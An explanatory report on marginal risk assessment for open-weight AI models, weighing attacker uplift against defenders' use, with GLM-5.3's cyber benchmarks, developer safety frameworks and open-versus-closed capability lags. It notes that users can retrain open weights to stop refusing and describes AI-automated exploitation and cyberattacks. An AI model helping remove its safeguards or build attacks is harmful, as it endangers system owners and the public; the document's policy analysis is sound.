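# Counting the defensive uses of a released AI model in its marginal risk assessment

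## What a marginal risk assessment measures, and where defenders enter it

A marginal risk assessment estimates how much harm making an AI model available would add to the harm people can already do with the tools they have. Developers and governments use these assessments mainly when deciding about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with the file of weights and enough computing power can run the model. With a closed model, the company keeps that file on its own servers and users send requests to the model over the internet.

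A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its control over the model. A company that hosts its model can watch for abuse and close abusers' accounts. Once other people have copies, it can do neither, and a moderately skilled user can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) traces the benefits of open weights to the same features, because users can adapt the model to their own work and run it without sending confidential data to anybody. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) observes that a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot reverse the release. The assessment therefore has to come before the release.

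The Chinese company Z.ai announced its model GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, while presenting the release as a boon for defenders. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reported that the weights went online on 28 August. A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, writing for the rival developer Anthropic, judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that the model significantly strengthens malicious actors and can also benefit people who secure systems.

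### Marginal risk, uplift and the comparison case

A marginal risk assessment measures how much a release changes risk compared with the situation without it, which is the comparison case. Kapoor and colleagues ask what risk open models add relative to older technologies, closed models or some other reference point. Uplift is the increase in what a person or group can do because they have the model.

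A free program for opening zip archives might have a flaw that lets a specially built archive run an attacker's code when somebody opens it. A moderately skilled criminal using tools already on the internet might need thirty days to find the flaw and build a working attack. If a newly published model cuts that to five days, the uplift is twenty-five days. But if the same criminal could rent a closed model that does the job in six days, the uplift is only one day, even if a demonstration of the new model looks alarming by itself. The closed model is a substitute, meaning something good enough for the same task that the person could get without the release.

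Kapoor and colleagues made this comparison on a very small scale. They gave ChatGPT, a closed system, and Llama 2, an open-weight model, the code behind a recently reported vulnerability in Zephyr, an operating system for small devices. Both pointed to the missing length check that could let data overrun the memory set aside for it. For that snippet, the open model offered an attacker nothing beyond what the closed one did, but it would be unwise to conclude much more from a single example.

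OpenAI researchers made the same kind of comparison before the company published its gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) uses the term "differential harm" for the change in malicious capabilities relative to existing technologies. Its baselines included other developers' open-weight models, such as DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. The researchers gave this difference more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because a developer can do little after publishing weights.

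The answer also depends on who the attacker is. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) distinguishes sophisticated attackers from opportunistic ones. A sophisticated attacker, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group, may be able to steal a withheld model's weights or buy access through an intermediary. An opportunistic attacker has few resources and acts mainly because a capable tool has become cheap and public. Where good substitutes exist, a release may add little to a state agency's capabilities but a great deal to an opportunist's.

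So far only attackers have had the model. The volunteers who maintain the zip program can also download the model. Perhaps they would have found the flaw in forty days with their existing tools and now find it in four. That is uplift in the same sense, and the assessor has to measure it against the same comparison case. Defensive credit is the reduction in expected harm that an assessment attributes to defenders' use of the released model. The thirty-six days saved do not measure that reduction, because a repair protects only the people who install it.

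### Where the question came from

Arguments about whether publication helps defenders more than attackers came to AI from computer security. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, but decided not to publish the weights of the larger versions immediately. It worried that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI described its staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the computer-security practice of telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public.

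Those who favoured openness drew on the same field. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published the code and later the larger weights. The team reasoned that malicious actors would build their own version anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat to prepare for it.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether ideas about software flaws transfer to AI research. They began with two factors that govern how much a publication helps attackers. The first is counterfactual possession, which is whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or getting it from each other. The second is their capacity to absorb and apply it, which depends on whether they would read and understand the research and how much money, equipment and further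 knowledge they would still need. Publication therefore most helps attackers who are competent enough to use the work but could not have produced it.

Both factors also apply to defenders, for whom Shevlane and Dafoe add three more: how many additional people will work on a solution once the research is published, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to get that solution to everyone who needs it.

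Fields differ widely on the last two. Programmers can often write a software patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master-key systems, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Defenders gain even less in nuclear engineering, where the design of a centrifuge helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help it build a better bunker.

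Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Much AI misuse exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone, which are hard to patch. Shevlane and Dafoe were also doubtful about using AI to detect AI. Grover's team had found that once its detector screened the fake articles, those that got through were harder to catch unless the detector was then trained on many of them.

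Shevlane and Dafoe's pessimism has less force for a model whose dangerous skill is finding flaws in software, because the thing to repair is code, and they rank digital systems as the easiest to repair at scale. But the older case for disclosure does not fully apply either. A researcher who discloses a flaw responsibly tells the maker about one known problem and allows time to fix it, whereas a developer who publishes a model gives everybody at once a means of finding problems that nobody has yet listed.

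Shevlane and Dafoe also reject an argument that marginal risk assessors usually accept. They think a researcher should not justify a publication by saying that similar work already exists or that another group will soon publish it, but should ask what decision they would want the whole field to take. This view has some merit. If each new model only has to be not much riskier than the last, every release can pass while the total risk climbs, as Tse and colleagues warn.

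### The six steps of the 2024 framework

Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea of marginal risk into a six-step procedure based on threat modelling in computer security. An assessor applies it to one kind of misuse at a time. Their worked example for software is automated vulnerability detection, which means using tools to find flaws with little human effort.

1. Threat identification. The assessor names the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who might do so with what resources. For vulnerability detection the actors range from individual hackers to state-sponsored attackers.

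2. Existing risk. How much of this misuse is possible without open models? Attackers have long used fuzzing, which means feeding a program unexpected input until something breaks, and free toolkits such as Metasploit. They also need only one usable flaw, whereas defenders have to deal with all of them.

3. Existing defences. Organisations already layer their protections, so that one failure does not expose everything, and run flaw-finding tools on their own systems. Some pay outsiders to report bugs.

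4. Evidence of marginal risk. Here the assessor asks what the open model adds to the existing risk and whether the existing defences already cope with it. A spam filter may catch a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated vulnerability detection with open models. They added that the host of a closed model might not recognise such misuse either, because defenders make the same requests.

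5. Ease of defending against new risks. Defenders will react, so the assessor has to anticipate new defences and improvements to old ones. In the worked case, language models had already extended the reach of a popular fuzzing tool, OSS-Fuzz, and Google was using them in its VirusTotal service to explain what a malicious file does.

6. Uncertainty and assumptions. The assessor sets out what the result depends on. For vulnerability detection, Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools, including tools built on open models, and would invest in using them.

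Steps three and five are entirely about defence, as is much of step four. The general description of the framework mentions defenders using an open model only in step five, where a bracketed example lists two uses, detecting disinformation (citing the Grover work) and improving fuzzing. Such uses have a far larger role in the worked case of automated vulnerability detection. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk there to be low, partly because they expected AI tools to favour defenders, who have better access to their own systems. They reached the opposite conclusion for sexual images of real people altered without consent, where open models had already caused clear harm and plausible defences seemed hard to find.

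The software result describes the models of February 2024 and is now dated. In August 2026, Axios reported an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents. The six-step procedure has remained more useful than the result, partly because few studies had followed anything like it. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against the steps and found six of the studies incomplete. The cyberattack study, by Seger and colleagues, discussed payments for reporting bugs but did not assess language models as tools for defenders. How much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones is still unclear, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

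Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework cannot settle a release decision. It has no mechanism for weighing benefits against marginal risk, and it leaves out what society loses if the developer does not publish the model. They discuss benefits separately and name five, including innovation, scientific research and transparency, but not the protection of software or public health. An assessor who follows the 2024 paper closely could therefore leave most defensive use out of both the risk and the benefit analysis without noticing.

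### Three things called defence

"Defence" can mean protections that exist before the release, new protections against misuse of the model, or defenders' own use of the model. Only the last can be credited to the release as a defensive benefit.

In the zip program example, the program's automatic updates and users' antivirus software are existing defences. They belong in the comparison case because they would exist without the model's release, and they limit how much of an attacker's uplift turns into harm. After the release, an email provider might write a new filter for the malicious archives that criminals are making with the model. This is a new defence against misuse, and the provider may not need the model to build it. The program's maintainers download the weights, use the model to search their own code, and repair the flaws they find. These repairs may remove flaws that attackers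 were already exploiting before the model existed.

In a hypothetical case, rigged archives cause 100 break-ins a year with existing defences in place. The release would add 30, and new filters would stop 10 of those. An assessor who ends the calculation there reports 20 additional break-ins a year. If the maintainers' use of the model prevents another 25, the total is 95, which is five fewer than without the release. Whether an assessor should make that last subtraction is disputed, but here it determines whether the release is judged harmful or protective.

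These categories can overlap. If the email provider uses the released model to write its filter, the filter is both a new defence against misuse and a use of the model by defenders, so the assessor must count it only once. A new filter may also stop some older attacks. Shevlane and Dafoe would treat part of that as a benefit of publication, because publishing can alert people to a danger they had neglected. It counts as defensive credit here only if the defenders needed the model.

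Defensive work counts in favour of a release only if defenders need the weights to do it, or can do it sooner or more widely because they have them. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it also offered to have a GLM model scan the code of open-source projects for bugs. The company could run those scans while keeping the weights on its own servers, so the bugs they find are not a reason to publish the weights.

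The framework that Z.ai co-wrote with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI gives defenders a more visible place than the 2024 paper did. Tse and colleagues list defenders' vulnerability research and incident response among the benefits of open weights. They also include defenders' use under "societal resilience", a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI, which helps determine how much risk is acceptable. An assessor who weighed the benefits against a risk threshold already raised for resilience would count the same defensive uses twice.

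## Deciding whether defensive uses belong in the assessment

An assessor who expects defenders to use a released model can treat that use in four ways. The zip-archive case, with 20 additional break-ins a year and 25 prevented, shows how the four ways differ.

The assessor can leave defensive uses out and report 20 additional break-ins a year. A second option is to report the same risk but list the 25 prevented break-ins separately, as a benefit for the decision-maker to consider. A third is to net within one kind of harm. Both numbers count break-ins through rigged archives, so the assessor can subtract one from the other and report five fewer break-ins a year. The most ambitious option is to net everything into a single welfare figure, which would include effects unrelated to archives, such as faster medical research or more convincing fraud, all converted into a common unit such as money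 or lives.

Separate reporting and netting use the same facts, but the choice between them matters when a rule depends on the risk figure. Suppose a company's policy forbids releasing any model that adds more than ten break-ins a year. Netting brings this model under the limit. If the benefit is listed separately, the model stays over the limit and can be released only if the policy lets benefits override it.

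Combining a release's effects into a single welfare figure requires weights for different kinds of harm and benefit, and nobody has those weights. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues that open weights lower the risk of people losing control of AI, because outside researchers can modify and inspect the models and because the public learns what AI can do. But outside researchers may also speed up AI progress, which the essay considers probably harmful overall. The essay does not fully defend the balance, since it depends on how much the extra safety research and public awareness are worth. To add break-ins to this total, an assessor would have to estimate how many stolen databases equal a tiny change in the probability of losing control of AI, and that guess could easily determine the result.

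### The case for counting them

The case for counting defensive uses starts from the definition of risk. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US government's standards institute, defines risk as a combination of the likelihood and size of a harm, which is roughly expected harm. The next premise is that defenders' use of a model changes expected harm, as the maintainers' repairs do. Finally, a marginal assessment has to describe the world as it would really be after the release, and in that world defenders can download the model too. An assessor who counts criminals' use but leaves out defenders' use will therefore overstate the release's expected harm.

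The NIST draft deals with misuse risk, the risk that somebody deliberately uses the model to cause harm, and someone could dispute the first premise by asking only about that risk. Suppose that criminals would have used the model for 10 of the 25 break-ins that the maintainers prevented, and older tools for the other 15. Preventing the 10 reduces misuse risk, so the assessor must still count some defensive use, but preventing the 15 does not. The answer to this narrower question is 10 additional break-ins a year, while the broader question, which counts all 25 prevented break-ins, still gives five fewer. Both questions are reasonable, but a government deciding whether a release is good for the public has more reason to ask the broader one, because the victims of a break-in are no better off if the burglar used an old tool.

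Whether defenders' use of a released model changes expected harm is an empirical question. If nobody installs the repairs defenders make with it, or if defenders already have an equally good closed model, defensive use should get zero credit, but the assessor has to check whether either condition holds before assigning that value.

How much omitting defensive uses distorts the result also depends on the capability. In an appendix on chemical and biological weapons, NIST rates help with turning an agent into a weapon and spreading it as predominantly harmful, with very limited legitimate uses. Help with planning experiments and reviewing literature has many legitimate uses and some potential for misuse. Ignoring the defensive value of advice on spreading a nerve agent would change the assessment very little, but ignoring the defensive value of a model that finds software flaws could change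 the conclusion, because attackers and defenders look for the same flaws.

### Objections to giving credit

Developers can measure a model's ability to attack on test systems before release, but nobody can yet observe the repairs that volunteers might make with it. Critics conclude that an assessor should not offset a measured danger with a hoped-for benefit. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, gives reasons to doubt the benefit itself. Defenders must guard every way in, and they cannot fully trust unreliable AI tools in the systems that attackers most want to reach. Zhang also cites early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking that AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term.

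But developers measure capability, and estimating harm from capability takes guesswork about attackers too. In NIST's example, a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time. Each attack then takes four-fifths as long, so the attacker could in theory carry out 25% more of them, and the added risk is a quarter of the existing harm. NIST warns that the true effect could be smaller, because each extra target may be harder to break into, or larger, because easier attacks attract more attackers. An estimate of how many more flaws maintainers will repair, based on test results and their available hours, would be no more speculative.

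So the objection supports holding harms and defensive benefits to the same standard of evidence, but not counting either as zero. Where nobody has tested the model on defensive work, it is better to report the two separately, because subtracting the benefits from the harms would give a guess the same weight as a measurement.

A developer also gains customers and reputation from a release, and claims about future repairs are easy to inflate. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that developers alone judge whether to publish weights, with no shared standards. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, warn that bias may lead companies to overrate their own safety measures and that competition could make this worse.

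This is a good reason to have somebody else make the estimate, or at least check it, but not to drop it, because a developer that wants to publish can understate the help to attackers just as easily as it can overstate the help to defenders. Competitors have incentives too. Anthropic, which assessed GLM-5.3, sells access to closed models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, requires extra approval when an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must then approve the risk report, in addition to the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. Other developers could apply the same rule whenever credit for defensive uses decides the outcome.

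The people a release protects may not be the people it harms. Large software companies have staff who can scan code and install patches. A small clinic may run a program whose maker abandoned it years ago, and NIST notes that many such systems can no longer receive patches even if somebody finds the flaws. Suppose all 25 prevented break-ins would have been at large companies and all 20 additional ones are at clinics. The release would still reduce break-ins by five overall, but it would make clinics less safe while protecting companies that are better able to absorb an attack.

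Defenders of netting can reply that most public decisions help some people and hurt others, and that withholding the model also has victims, the 25 companies. That justifies computing a total, but the assessor should also show the result for each group, which is easy to do. If a break-in at a clinic does more damage than one at a software company, the assessor should weight break-ins by the harm they do instead of just counting them.

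Published weights cannot be recalled, so attackers keep whatever help the weights give them. Defenders keep their copies too, and the flaws they have repaired mostly stay repaired. Giving defensive uses too much credit is still a more serious mistake than giving them too little, because a developer who publishes on that basis cannot undo the release, while one who underestimates the credit and waits a month loses a month's protection.

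That is a reason to be cautious about the size of the credit. NIST recommends that developers consider a "margin of safety", a buffer in the risk estimate that should be larger when the risk is more severe or less certain, partly because attackers keep learning how to misuse a model after its release. An assessor could be similarly cautious by using the low end of the range for defensive credit and the high end for uplift.

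Rare catastrophes are a stronger objection to counting defensive uses. A release might prevent thousands of small thefts worth $50 million a year, but add a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a power grid attack that would do $50 billion of damage. The expected damage from the attack is also $50 million a year, so the two cancel. Few people would call that release harmless, because a country recovers from small thefts, while a long power cut could kill people and set off further failures.

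A proper estimate of expected harm already includes the catastrophe and its deaths, and defenders may make the catastrophe less likely, for instance by repairing the software that runs the grid. But the estimate relies on a probability that nobody can estimate well, and if the true chance is one in two hundred, the release causes five times as much expected harm as it prevents. NIST suggests scaling up existing losses to estimate the harm from common crimes, and multiplying impact by the increase in likelihood for rare disasters. An assessor who subtracts prevented harm from added harm should keep the two kinds separate in the same way. Prevented thefts can offset additional thefts, but only evidence that defenders will protect the grid should offset a threat to the grid.

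On balance, the arguments support subtracting the defensive credit from the uplift within one kind of harm and one level of severity, as long as the assessor reports both figures alongside the net result. Readers who distrust the credit can then ignore it.

### The boiling frog objection

A more general objection is that marginal assessment, with or without defensive credit, can let total risk climb even when each company reasonably judges its own contribution small. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic, and Tse and colleagues warn about the same rise in total risk. If a rule permits any release that adds no more than 2% to existing risk, 35 releases at that limit would double the risk.

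*Marginal risk is BS* adds that a developer can satisfy such a rule by moving at the same pace in smaller steps. Small increases from several developers also add up. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by 10%.

A commenter on the essay gave a more extreme example, in which each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first such system has a 90% chance of being misaligned enough to do so. The chance of catastrophe is 86.4% with two developers and 89.28% with three, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The commenter meant to correct the essay's assumption that one developer's share would be roughly the total divided by the number of developers, and the essay's author accepted the correction. But the example strengthens the objection, because the third developer's marginal risk would be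 small in a situation that nobody should tolerate.

Credit for defensive uses can slow this build-up or hide it. If every release reduces harm on balance, the reductions also add up, but overestimated credit can hide an increase in harm. Suppose a release adds 20 break-ins and prevents 15, but the developer claims it prevents 25. The assessment then shows five fewer break-ins when there are actually five more. The next assessor uses the resulting world as the comparison case, and nobody corrects the error. Two developers who publish similar models in the same month might also both claim credit for the same repairs, although maintainers can fix a flaw only once.

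The usual answer is to measure from a fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The post-AI baseline shifts as developers release riskier models. With a fixed baseline, an assessor can set a fixed limit on the total from all causes. For example, if there were 100 archive break-ins in 2023, the limit might be 150 a year, whatever share the newest model contributes. Defensive uses still count, because repairs keep the total down. The assessor can check claims about their benefits against the number of break-ins that actually occurred, but cannot do the same for a catastrophe that has never happened.

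A fixed threshold is harder to use once other developers have crossed it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's promise, under its first policy, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic replaced that approach in February 2026, explaining that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still uses a fixed baseline for at least one danger, the development of new chemical and biological weapons. There, it compares what a well-funded team could do using the model with what the same team could do using only the best models of 2023. Anthropic also says it will acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms even when its own contribution to them is relatively small.

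An assessor needs the fixed baseline to judge whether the total risk is tolerable, and the moving one to see what a single developer's decision can still change. Neither baseline gives any one company a reason to hold the total risk down. *Marginal risk is BS* briefly considers capping how fast a developer may increase marginal risk, but a cap for each company would still let the total risk grow with the number of companies. Williams and colleagues think the boiling frog outcome is especially plausible if no regulator or other body monitors the total risk.

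### What official guidance does with defensive benefits

*Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), sets marginal risks and marginal benefits side by side under headings such as public safety and geopolitics. It reports the two separately and has no risk score that a defensive benefit could lower. NTIA thought quantifying either side would be extremely difficult, even for someone who could predict a model's performance perfectly. It recommended that the government instead monitor warning signs, including the abilities of the best closed models, which open models are likely to match within months or years.

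In the second draft of its voluntary guidance on misuse risk, from January 2025, NIST weighs benefits after assessing risk. The guidance explicitly covers marginal risk. When estimating that risk, developers should account for how well prepared society already is to defend itself. When they later choose precautions, an increase in expected benefits can change how much risk they tolerate. NIST also tells developers to update their estimates if the world becomes more or less vulnerable. Repairs that defenders have already made with a released model could therefore lower a later estimate, but NIST does not tell developers to deduct them in advance. In an appendix on cyberattacks, NIST says that whether and how defensive uses can counteract offensive ones will vary with the capability and the state of cybersecurity, and it asks for further study. A note added in March 2026 to *New NIST Guide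 Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) still treats the second draft as the updated version.

The International AI Safety Reports come from a group of more than 100 independent experts and 30 countries. According to Zhang, the 2026 edition divides protection into four layers: training measures, deployment measures, monitoring after deployment, and societal resilience. Better defences therefore reduce risk in this scheme as part of society's response to AI. Zhang describes no step in which an assessor credits a release with the defences it makes possible. The report also cautions that marginal risk results can mislead when assessors do not use the same comparison case.

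The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Williams and colleagues say its security commitment appears to allow a company to compare its model with open ones. They find it less clear whether a company may do the same when deciding on safety measures, such as those that prevent misuse. Their discussion of the Code covers which models a company may use for comparison, and does not mention any allowance for counting a model's help to defenders.

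### What developers' frameworks do

Anthropic separates assessing risk from weighing benefits most clearly. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, it first analyses the absolute risk that remains for each threat after its safeguards, then assesses overall risk, and only then explains whether the benefits justify that risk. Help to defenders can be a reason to accept the assessed risk, but it cannot lower it. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on an argument about marginal risk, it must also compare its safeguards with competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The policy's table of thresholds covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but not cyberattacks, where defensive use is likely to matter most.

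OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) opens by acknowledging that capable AI brings significant benefits as well as new risks. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, however, says that OpenAI's safety group assesses residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, and then recommends whether a model is safe enough to deploy. That description does not mention benefits to defenders. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also treats deciding whether to accept a risk as a separate step after the analysis.

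The Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. The conditions, which Williams and colleagues quote, are that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that OpenAI must announce it and stay more protective than the other developer. These rules may soon change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework. OpenAI was still using the existing version on 1 September when, in *Path to Astra*, it first gave a model its highest rating for cyberattack capability.

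Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 is unusual in addressing open release directly. In the passage that Williams and colleagues quote, the company says it may adjust its recommended security levels if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Defensive uses could presumably count among those benefits. They would be weighed against the risk after it had been assessed, and could justify publishing weights that the company would otherwise protect.

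Meta's framework of February 2025 leaves less room for counting defensive uses. Meta considers benefits when deciding how to release a model that falls below its "critical" threshold. A model reaches that threshold if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without it, so helping defenders in other areas would not bring the model back below the threshold. Williams and colleagues point out that if Meta decides the benefits justify releasing a model with weaker safeguards, companies that measure themselves against Meta may weaken theirs too, without having shown that their own models help defenders.

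## Fixing what each side could use without the release

An assessor has to measure uplift and defensive credit against the same comparison case. In the zip-archive example, the criminal's uplift was twenty-five days against older tools but only one day against a rented closed model. The maintainers needed forty days with their existing tools and four with the new model. Suppose they could also rent the closed model, and would find the flaw with it in five days.

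If both sides can already rent closed models, the release saves the criminal and the maintainers one day each. But an assessor might argue that criminals can already rent something nearly as good, so the release saves them only one day, and then count thirty-six days for the maintainers because they used to need forty. Each number is correct on its own, but the first assumes closed models are for rent and the second assumes they aren't, so subtracting one from the other gives a meaningless result. It is just as wrong to count twenty-five days for the criminal and one for the maintainers.

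Both sides can be measured against the same comparison case even if their options differ. If the maintainers cannot afford the closed model and the criminal pays for it with a stolen card, the release saves the criminal one day and the maintainers thirty-six. An assessor can report that imbalance, but needs evidence of what each side could use without the release.

### Listing the substitutes

For each group, the assessor checks whether its members could do the same work with a hosted closed model, an earlier open model, a stolen or copied model, or conventional tools. Copying includes distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. A first list for software flaws might look like this.

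| Group | Hosted closed models | Earlier open models | Stolen or copied models | Conventional tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | Can buy access through intermediaries | Can run them on their own hardware | Can attempt theft or distillation | Have specialists and custom tools |
| Opportunistic attackers | Can open accounts, but risk refusals and bans | Can rent a hosted copy | Probably out of reach | Have free attack toolkits |
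| Large software companies | Can pay, and may get early access | Can run them on their own hardware | Not a lawful option | Have fuzzers and security staff |
| Volunteer maintainers | Depend on price and donated access | Can rent a hosted copy | Not a lawful option | Have free fuzzers but little time |

These entries need checking task by task. Commey counts a substitute only if it is adequate for a particular capability over a particular period. One model may replace another for finding flaws but not for breaking into a network unaided, reconstructing an attack or getting patches installed.

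When Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, anyone could already download its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Z.ai's model card reports results on CyberGym, a test of 1,507 tasks in finding software flaws. GLM-5.3 solved 84.5% of them, Kimi K3 80.0% and GLM-5.2 77.2%. Crediting defenders with the whole 84.5% would repeat the thirty-six-day mistake. GLM-5.3 solved about 110 more tasks than GLM-5.2 and about 68 more than Kimi K3.

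The gain in building attacks was much larger. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks in exploiting flaws, GLM-5.3 solved 130 within six hours, against 70 for Kimi K3 and 39 for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 solved more than three times as many exploiting tasks as GLM-5.2, but only about a tenth more of the finding tasks. Judged only by its own scores, 84.5% for finding flaws and 15% for exploiting them, it would look mainly useful for defense. The comparison with GLM-5.2 slightly understates the defensive gain, because GLM-5.2 already scored 77% on finding flaws and had little room to improve, and GLM-5.3 eliminated about a third of the remaining failures. Still, most of what the release added to existing open models was skill in exploitation.

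GLM-5.3 adds less for defenders who can use strong closed models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6% on CyberGym, so GLM-5.3 adds almost nothing to the flaw-finding ability of a company that already pays for Sol, though the company may want open weights for confidential code or for requests that hosted models refuse. Anthropic had also given selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Fasano and colleagues describe as already able to build complete attacks unaided in April. GLM-5.3 added little to what those defenders could do, but it may have added a good deal for maintainers outside the programme. For open-source maintainers, the comparison case should also include the code scans that Z.ai offered to run itself.

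### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how far open models lag behind closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses two kinds of test to match each open model with the closed model that performed about as well, then counts the months between their release dates.

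One test was a set of 70 short tasks in skills such as finding flaws, exploiting websites and breaking codes. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and eight for an expert with more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task, with a limit on each attempt of 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

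The other test was a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a weaker closed model, Sonnet 4.5, of about the same age. Based on both tests, AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had found for open models released between January and September 2025.

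AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The networks also have no active defenders. But AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reached a similar result with different tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) places the model's cyber capabilities level with those of Opus 4.6.

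A lag in months can hide a large difference in ability when the best closed models have just improved sharply, as they did in April 2026. In CAISI's evaluation on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 and Mythos Preview scored 57.2. Later in July, a joint test by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. But it did not achieve arbitrary code execution on the target in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

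In a later estimate for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3 was the best open model on Epoch's index of cyber capability. The best closed models had reached its score six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates the finding to 16 October 2026. For general capability, Epoch AI had found an average lag of only four months since January.

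AISI's estimate of four to seven months and Epoch's of six to seven came from different tests and different models, so the change between them doesn't show that the gap is widening. Epoch's cyber index also measures attack more than defense, since most of its roughly fifteen benchmarks test how well a model constructs exploits. No comparable index exists for repairing software. Other tests of attack ability also place GLM-5.3 ahead of earlier open models and behind the best closed ones. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the firm's best result for an open model.

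These lags show roughly how long people with access to the best closed models have before a comparable open model appears. An assessor of GLM-5.3 instead needs to estimate how soon another open model would have matched it if Z.ai had not released the weights. That could be much less than six months, because several other companies publish strong models, or more than six months if those companies also decide to withhold theirs.

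### Running costs and hardware

An open model that is no more capable than a closed one can still add to what each side can do if it is cheaper. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one 100-million-token run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, AISI found that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

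For a volunteer project, $1,000 would cover about 66 tasks with Opus 4.6, 163 with GLM-5.2, or more than 3,500 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A criminal scanning for victims could make the same savings, so they belong on both sides of the assessment. These figures are rough because AISI did not run the open models through their developers' own services, and the comparison covers only tasks that were easy for both models.

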